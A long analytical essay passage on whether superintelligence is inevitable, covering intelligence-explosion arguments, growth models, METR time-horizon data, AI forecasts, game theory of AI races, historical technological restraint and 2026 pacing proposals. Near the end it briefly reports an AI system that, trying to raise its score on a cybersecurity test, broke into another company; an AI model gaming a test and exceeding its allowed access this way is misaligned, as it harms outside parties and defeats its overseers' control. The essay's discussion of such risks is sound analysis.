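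Rivals had already taken the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient at making decisions. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports his complaint that rivals repeat slogans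 about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

None of these executives proposed replacing humans, and their stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest. The distinction between governing and completing a task is real, but it works better for some decisions than for others. People who favour handing control to machines often point to self-driving cars. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so accident figures can show whether the machine should drive. But people disagree about what a fair economic result would be, so no such figures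 could show how an economy should reward people. An AI that distributed income would therefore be governing, even if somebody called it a task.

People could also lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any longer. Voters might still elect governments, but ministers who could not follow the machines' reasoning would have little choice except to accept their advice.

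## Does accelerating progress make superintelligence and uploading inevitable?

Sutton expects machines to take over regardless of what people want, and Moravec saw no alternative to humanity's retirement. Such predictions usually rest on one of two arguments. The first is that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The second is that technology will keep accelerating because it has done so for so long. Either argument could hold for superintelligence but not for uploading.

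### The intelligence explosion argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the first argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

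In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restated this as premises. He uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one vastly more intelligent than us.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before too long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents intelligent machines from using their ability to design other machines. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only that AI++ will come unless something stops it. AI++ would therefore be inevitable only in the milder of the two senses, in which an old bridge will fall unless somebody repairs it.

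Hutter lists the defeaters Chalmers considers, meaning things that could stop an intelligence explosion. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or machines might never become good enough to start the process. Designers might get stuck with a machine that no small change would improve, although a completely different design would be better. A disaster might intervene, or people might prevent the explosion or not want it. Hutter and Chalmers both think this last possibility, "disinclination", is the most likely defeater, though neither thinks it very likely.

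Diminishing returns could also defeat the argument, because Good's reasoning shows that each machine would design a better one but not how much better it would be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of intelligence, the second 150 and the third 175, with each gain half the size of the last. The machines would keep improving forever but never reach 200.

After hearing Chalmers give a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the IEET website that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Hutter thinks Chalmers can manage without a definition, because many abilities go along with intelligence and the argument works if those abilities grow. A machine that was far better than people at designing chips, running companies and winning arguments would change the world whether or not philosophers called it intelligent. But this reply assumes that the abilities would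 grow together, and a machine might become superb at designing other machines while remaining mediocre at diplomacy.

### Can growth run to infinity?

Hutter reserves the word "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time, and quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 argument for expecting one. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once computers do the research at human level, the first doubling takes two years. The computers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which time computing speed would be infinite.

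Ordinary exponential growth never does this. If x is the level of technology, exponential growth means that x rises at a rate proportional to its level:

dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀e^(kt)

This is finite at every date. In Yudkowsky's example, faster computers have a higher level to build on and also do the building more quickly, so growth is proportional to the square of the level:

dx/dt = kx², so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

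Here x becomes infinite when t = 1/(kx₀). The table compares two technologies that both start at level 1 and at first grow by 10 per cent a year (k = 0.1).

| Years | Growth proportional to the level | Growth proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 100 | 22,026 | – |

The point where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards, often near the right-hand edge of a graph, depends only on the graph's scale. It therefore cannot mark the date of a singularity.

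Yudkowsky's series also assumes that every part of the work speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes one year of thinking and one year of building factories and making chips, and only the thinking speeds up. The second doubling then takes a year and a half, and the third a year and a quarter. Later doublings get closer to a year but never take less, so growth ends up exponential again, at twice the original pace.

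Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out true infinity, but thinks a planet turned into the best possible computers would be near enough. That is reasonable, since a superintelligence need not be infinitely intelligent. Speed is not the same as intelligence. If a virtual world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no difference, and outsiders would see the same ordinary lives go by too quickly to follow.

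### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law covers technology as a whole, not only machines that improve themselves. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. But another technology takes over and builds on the first, as computing passed from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

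If each technology lasts 20 years and multiplies performance by ten, the first takes performance from 1 to 10, the second from 10 to 100 and the third from 100 to 1,000. The third adds 900 in the time the first took to add 9, so its curve is much steeper. Together, the three curves form an exponential.

Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable* that Kurzweil extends the pattern back to the Big Bang. He places the first chemical structures, life, brains and human technology on a single curve, along with the singularity, the merging of human and machine intelligence that he dates to the mid-2040s. After that he expects intelligence to spread through the universe until it has reorganised all matter and energy for computing.

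Theodore Modis, whose work on complexity supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when the curve will level off. Past data can do little to settle this. The next table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double each period.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
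|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five periods hardly anyone could measure well enough to tell the three apart. Modis has had trouble with this too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the internet's growth and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. About 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet, and Fisher and Severini note that the figure is still rising.

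The law also requires a new technology to take over when an old one stops improving, and sometimes none does. Trains were faster than horses and aircraft were faster than trains, but airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, and Concorde, which was faster, was retired in 2003. Kurzweil could say that progress moved from travel to computing, but if "technology as a whole" means whatever is improving fastest, the law will seem true in almost any age.

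Fisher and Severini describe long-run progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the problems that hold it up. Progress accelerates if innovations come faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. They cite work by economists suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world needs twice as many researchers every 13 years to keep progress steady. AI could supply them, so the case for further acceleration now depends heavily on whether machines can do research.

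### Adams, Vinge and the choice of milestones

Hutter calls Kurzweil a master of plotting accelerating curves, but repeats a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about how Kurzweil selects the data. People remember recent events in detail and the distant past only in outline. A historian listing major inventions in 1900 might include the steam engine, the railway, the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light, but only fire and a few tools from the Stone Age. The gaps between entries would shrink towards 1900, so history would seem to have been speeding up.

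Robin Hanson avoids choosing milestones by using estimates of economic output. By these estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another similar jump might mean doubling every month or even every week. These estimates are better evidence than a list of inventions, but two jumps, one of about 280-fold and the other of 60-fold, are not enough to show that a third must come.

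The American historian Henry Adams had an idea similar to the technological singularity sixty years before Irving John Good, whom History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits with the concept. In 1904 Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" based on the rate at which coal production was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

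In an essay of 1909, Adams divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and a final one about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the same method gave about 2025. But the method can't be a law of nature, because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 gives a phase of about 17 years, while the same period measured as 3,600 months gives a phase of 60 months, or five years.

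Coal output did not follow Adams's law either. By his estimate, it doubled roughly every ten years. At that rate it would have grown almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it rose a little over tenfold. Adams's method gave 1921 as readily as 2025 and could not have predicted the rapid advance of AI, though that advance may tempt people to say he was right about 2025.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge instead argued in 1983 that people could be more certain that a singularity was coming than about how it would happen. The process "cannot yet be predicted", he wrote, but this was "not important". Such confidence can be reasonable, just as someone who doesn't know a river's course can still be sure that it runs to lower ground, because water flows downhill. But Vinge needed an equally good reason to think that technology always leads to greater intelligence.

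In 1993 Vinge gave three reasons for expecting superhuman intelligence: technological acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and competition between people who want such machines first. He predicted that people would have the means to create it within 30 years, by 2023. He also gave a wider window for the singularity, from 2005 to 2030. Smith (2026) recalls this window, which has four years left, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* If machines surpass us by then, Vinge's forecast will have been impressive, but that won't show that the outcome was certain.

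### Must AI transform society, or will it probably?

Fisher and Severini divide the debate by how sure people are. "Transformationalists" expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match or surpass humans across many kinds of task, to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this must happen. They include Vinge, Kurzweil and Sam Altman, who wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" future. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it will probably happen. Bostrom considers a posthuman future likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible, but he doesn't regard either condition as guaranteed.

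Sceptics are similarly divided. Modis offers rival forecasts, while the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts the value of such long-range forecasting.

According to Fisher and Severini, a transformationalist has to believe three things: that intelligence need not be biological, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who thought these were independent and each 90 per cent likely would be 73 per cent confident of all three. That is plenty of reason to prepare for AGI, but the strong version of transformationalism requires certainty about all three, which nobody has grounds for.

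They also suspect that some weak transformationalists got their confidence from strong ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. Only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences run by the survey's organisers. These attendees may have been more inclined than most to expect AGI.

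Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that evidence may never settle these questions. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that AI trained on human work will do better than humans. That doubt was easier to believe in January 2025, when they were writing. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes AI solving hundreds of mathematical problems, including some that leading experts had failed to solve for decades. Evidence can therefore settle part of the dispute, even if it cannot show whether the next century will resemble the last.

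### Is the singularity a religious prophecy?

Critics have often called the singularity a secular version of a religious idea. It includes a higher being, an escape from death and a date on which history as we know it will end. Kurzweil has made the comparison easy by calling the singularity our "destiny" and describing the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. He also answered "Not yet" when someone in a documentary about him asked whether God exists.

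The prediction could be true even though it resembles a religious prophecy. Prophets warned for centuries that fire from heaven would destroy whole cities, and nuclear missiles can now do that. A forecast is true if the event happens, however much its believers wanted or feared it. The resemblance does suggest that people might accept the forecast without enough evidence. That is a reason to examine the evidence, which critics who only point out the resemblance have not done.

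The charge is much stronger against the claim of inevitability. Data about microchips cannot show that the universe has a purpose, and people who believe the singularity is destined never have to count a missed deadline as evidence against it. Fisher and Severini make a similar complaint about Mustafa Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023). They argue that Suleyman avoids talk of cosmic purpose only by treating technology as a single thing with its own fate.

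### How fast is AI improving?

The most discussed figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

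In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace horizons would grow tenfold every year, from 27 hours to about seven working weeks by late 2027 and well over a year of full-time work by late 2028.

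This growth might be exponential or faster. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. But an exponential has a constant doubling time, and the measured doubling time has roughly halved. That could be the start of an explosion or a one-time speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. If that kind of training explains the change, progress may not speed up again in the same way.

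Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in capability. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so models could cross that range quickly without becoming much more capable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but plausible errors could make the horizons themselves more than twice as long or less than half as long.

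A larger objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures on how AI performs inside two companies. The forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with 80 per cent success were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If this length doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is only about 18 months of progress. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so AI's progress on real work may be slower, not just delayed.

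Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. By definition, a superintelligence would have to be better than the best people at this kind of work too.

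### Is the feedback loop under way?

Good's argument would become much more than a thought experiment if AI were already speeding up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that it is. It estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

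Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

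The group tried several methods, and most pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods extend recent trends at the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasts are also volatile. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group had warned that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that this alone can lead to very different dates.

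The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. The group had overestimated the speed of progress, but came much closer than most people who thought the whole scenario absurd.

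Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's evidence strongly supports the conclusion that AI may soon take over AI research, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress may then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson calls such an explosion "far from inevitable".

For the loop to accelerate, better AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase the whole research effort, and the extra effort has to produce much better AI. Davidson is most doubtful about the second step. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so a million more of them would not be much use if they had to share the same computers. Progress has already doubled without running into this limit, which rules out the most pessimistic view of it, but the limit could still appear later. The factories in Yudkowsky's series have the same problem.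 Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of an explosion driven by better software alone at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Patel has moved towards the earlier dates and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, since researchers can test whether a new idea improves a model without a theory of why.

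That comparison is persuasive for well-defined experiments, but less so for deciding which experiments matter. Even the most confident of these forecasters are weak transformationalists in Fisher and Severini's terms. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown in order to make a forecast, though they want the companies to slow down. Their figures therefore cannot show that superintelligence would arrive whatever people did. They do make superintelligence hard to dismiss as a distant fantasy, and even Erdil's odds are high for an event of that size.

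### Does any of this bring uploading closer?

METR measures how well AI writes software, trains models and finds security flaws. Getting better at these tasks doesn't by itself make it possible to scan a brain. AI can help to trace neurons and perhaps to infer how they behave, but somebody still has to prepare the tissue and record neural activity in living animals. Faster thinking would speed up the planning and analysis of these experiments much more than the experiments themselves.

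Extrapolations like Kurzweil's are little help in predicting uploading. Biologists mapped the wiring of a worm's 300 or so neurons in 1986 and of a fly's 140,000 in 2024, so the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, they would map a mouse brain around 2062 and a human brain around 2106. But researchers expect to have the mouse map within 10 to 15 years, far ahead of the trend. We can't tell from only two data points which date is more likely.

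The best argument that fast AI progress will lead to uploading comes from the Transhumanist FAQ, which says a superintelligence could develop the technology. But a machine could be superintelligent without being able to upload anyone. AI that can do every job would also remove one of the commercial reasons for emulating brains, since nobody would need copies of human workers.

Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029. That once seemed extravagant, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to pass the best experts at about that time or sooner, while Erdil's median forecast for human-level AI is about a decade after Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Nobody knows how to measure that, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

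In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for successful uploading. That now looks much too early unless superintelligence arrives first and helps. On present expectations, biologists may only just have mapped a mouse brain by then. He also expected scientists to reach human-level AI largely by studying the brain and copying its methods. Instead, developers trained enormous networks on text and other data while the brain remained mostly unmapped. Kurzweil may be nearly right about when AI will reach human level, but because developers took a different route, uploading is far behind AI.

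## Could people choose not to build superintelligence?

The forecasts in the last section assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If people could prevent superintelligence, it would be inevitable only in the milder sense that it will come unless they do. Those who think people can't prevent it usually point to competition.

### Why a ban might fail

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," wrote Vinge (1993) in *Technological Singularity*. He expected work towards it to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would lead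 people to favour the dangerous version.

That is a good reason to expect a ban by one country to fail. If every country able to build superintelligence joined a ban and kept to it, nobody would be left to build it first. So the argument depends on how likely somebody is to refuse or cheat, which Vinge didn't examine.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a more careful reason to doubt that people can leave a technology alone forever. His technological completion conjecture suggests that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. They may neglect a line of research for decades, but better instruments and understanding will one day make it so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Suppose superintelligence would cost $10 billion to build today,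 and the cost fell by two thirds each year. After ten years it would cost about $170,000, and inspectors would have to watch almost everybody instead of a few large companies.

The conjecture gives no dates, though, and Bostrom points out that people need not use a capability once they have it. He also says the conjecture would be false if some possible technology were too difficult for anyone ever to build, or if people never developed something they could have, even though the rest of science carried on. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so using the conjecture to argue that such a ban is impossible would assume the answer.

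Three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, go much further. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. (Erdil is the forecaster whose median date for full automation is 2040, so he doesn't think that what is inevitable must also be close.)

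Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover technologies in a more or less fixed order. Much of their evidence comes from inventions that several people made at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The Spanish and the Aztecs had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues think any attempt to prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages will fail.

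The telephone would evidently have been invented without Bell, but nobody was trying to stop it, so its history is little evidence of what happens when people do try to stop a technology. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago also points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Societies can therefore go a very long time without putting a useful invention to practical use. Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when it could improve.

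### When should two rivals race?

Game theory can show when competition would force people to build something they would rather not have. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, describes a game in which two rivals each have wealth worth 10, and building superintelligence costs 1. If only one builds it, the builder takes everything the other has. If both build it, neither gains an advantage. But if either builds it, there is a probability p that it destroys everything both have.

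If A builds alone, A can expect 9 − 20p. If both build, each can expect −1 − 10p. Anyone who halts while the other builds loses 10 either way, and if both halt nothing changes. The table gives the result for A. (Grace used risks of 0 and 50 per cent, and the other rows follow from the same rules.)

| Risk of disaster | Both halt | A builds alone | B builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
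| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 20% | 0 | 5 | −10 | −3 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 95% | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10.5 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, A does better by building than by halting, whatever B does. If B halts, building gives A 5 rather than 0, and if B builds, it gives A −3 rather than −10. The same is true for B, so both build and each loses 3, although both would have preferred a joint halt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the AI companies' situation.

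Inspections could change this. Suppose the rivals agree to halt, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat in time. A cheat who is caught loses the 1 already spent and another 4 in sanctions. At a risk of 20 per cent, cheating against an honest rival is worth 5(1 − d) − 5d, or 5 − 10d, which is negative if inspectors catch more than half of cheats. Without the sanctions, they would need to catch more than five in six.

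Greater fear of disaster also changes what A should do. With these payoffs, if the risk is between 45 and 90 per cent, A should build if B builds and halt if B halts, so a joint halt can last without inspectors. Above 90 per cent, A should halt whatever B does. The 45 per cent threshold is much too high if people value their lives more than their wealth. If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10, a joint halt becomes stable at a risk of only about 8 per cent. But the risk at which A should stop even if B keeps going is still 90 per cent, so fear is much less effective at getting one rival to leave a race than at keeping both from starting one.

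Voluntary restraint also requires both rivals to be afraid. If A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B at 95 per cent, A will build superintelligence and B's caution will not prevent it. The people who run AI companies disagree about the risk at least this much, which makes voluntary restraint fragile.

Real companies also have options besides building or halting. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. If an unsafe machine has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and one side puts everything into speed, the other side's best choice is still to put everything into safety. It would certainly lose the race, but the winner's machine would be safer. Grace claims only that racing isn't obviously the right response to a rival who is racing, not that the model is realistic.

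### What have people held back before?

History offers evidence of how strong competitive pressure is in practice. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethical concerns. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas adds many more examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet.

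Human cloning looks like the clearest case of people successfully holding back a technology. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning without a binding world treaty. Barnett and colleagues accept that this is a real counterexample to their view, but they don't think it shows much, because a cloned genius would take 20 years to grow up and a country that allowed cloning would wait decades for any advantage. Their reply is fair, since a better AI model can earn money within weeks and a single illegal clone would not endanger everybody else.

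Nuclear power is a case of partial restraint. American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could give up reactors because they could burn coal or gas instead. If they are right, restraint on superintelligence might depend on whether it has a substitute. Narrower AI systems may be one for some purposes, since they could perhaps find many of the same medical cures as a superintelligence. But a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would not feel safe with a narrower system of its own.

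Biological weapons resemble superintelligence more closely, because an engineered plague could kill the people who released it. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. No state is known to have used them in a major war since. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme for years after signing it. Restraint by most countries still reduced the danger, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one country cheated on that scale.

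Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the proper test of restraint, because nothing else could do what they do. Many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and the states themselves abandoned most of them. Many people in the 1950s expected far less restraint. Yet nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and restraint would fail if even one superintelligence were built and escaped its makers' control.

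Historical examples like these need care, and Maas says that many of the roughly 160 candidates on his longer list need much more analysis. In *Paths Untaken*, he suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol as more masculine, but poor battery range may explain most of it. However, people forget weapons that were planned but never built, so they probably underestimate how common restraint has been.

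Drago complains that Mechanize's theory can't be disproved, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up didn't offer a decisive advantage. They could meet this objection by specifying in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be to count as decisive. Superintelligence would presumably qualify if it worked as its makers intended. Grace says that nobody has any reason to build it if it would probably kill its makers.

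Maas thinks AI would be harder to restrain than most of these technologies. Restraint was easier in the past when a project took a long time and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Companies earn money from every improvement in AI, and several are competing to make the next one. But AI is harder to hide than germs, because training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Inspectors might therefore catch more than half of violators, at least until building such a system became cheaper.

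### What are people trying now?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The requirement of public support is close to the consent that Häggström thinks Bostrom overlooked.

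Employees of the AI companies have asked for something milder. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, in case people need them. The signatories describe a prisoner's dilemma in which every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Axios, OpenAI paused training that summer after an AI system trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test broke into the company Hugging Face. Altman then said that "we may have to pace" AI development.

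In September Amodei joined them, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. His reasons, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

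The delay may be substantial for Anthropic, but it hardly slows AI as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a postponement several times as long would be only a week or two.

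Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to extend Lifland's estimates to superintelligence:

| If the wait applied throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
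|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays add up because companies wait again after each new model, but the total is not larger because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of AI progress, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks the figure is closer to 85.

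In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He hopes that slowing down could gain a year or two, but he also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay that long would therefore probably use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if China is determined to race.

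A deal not to build superintelligence would need inspections. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The 1987 treaty on those missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases. It held for three decades before the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Delaying superintelligence for thirty years would be very useful, even if the deal then ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' own slowdowns are a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

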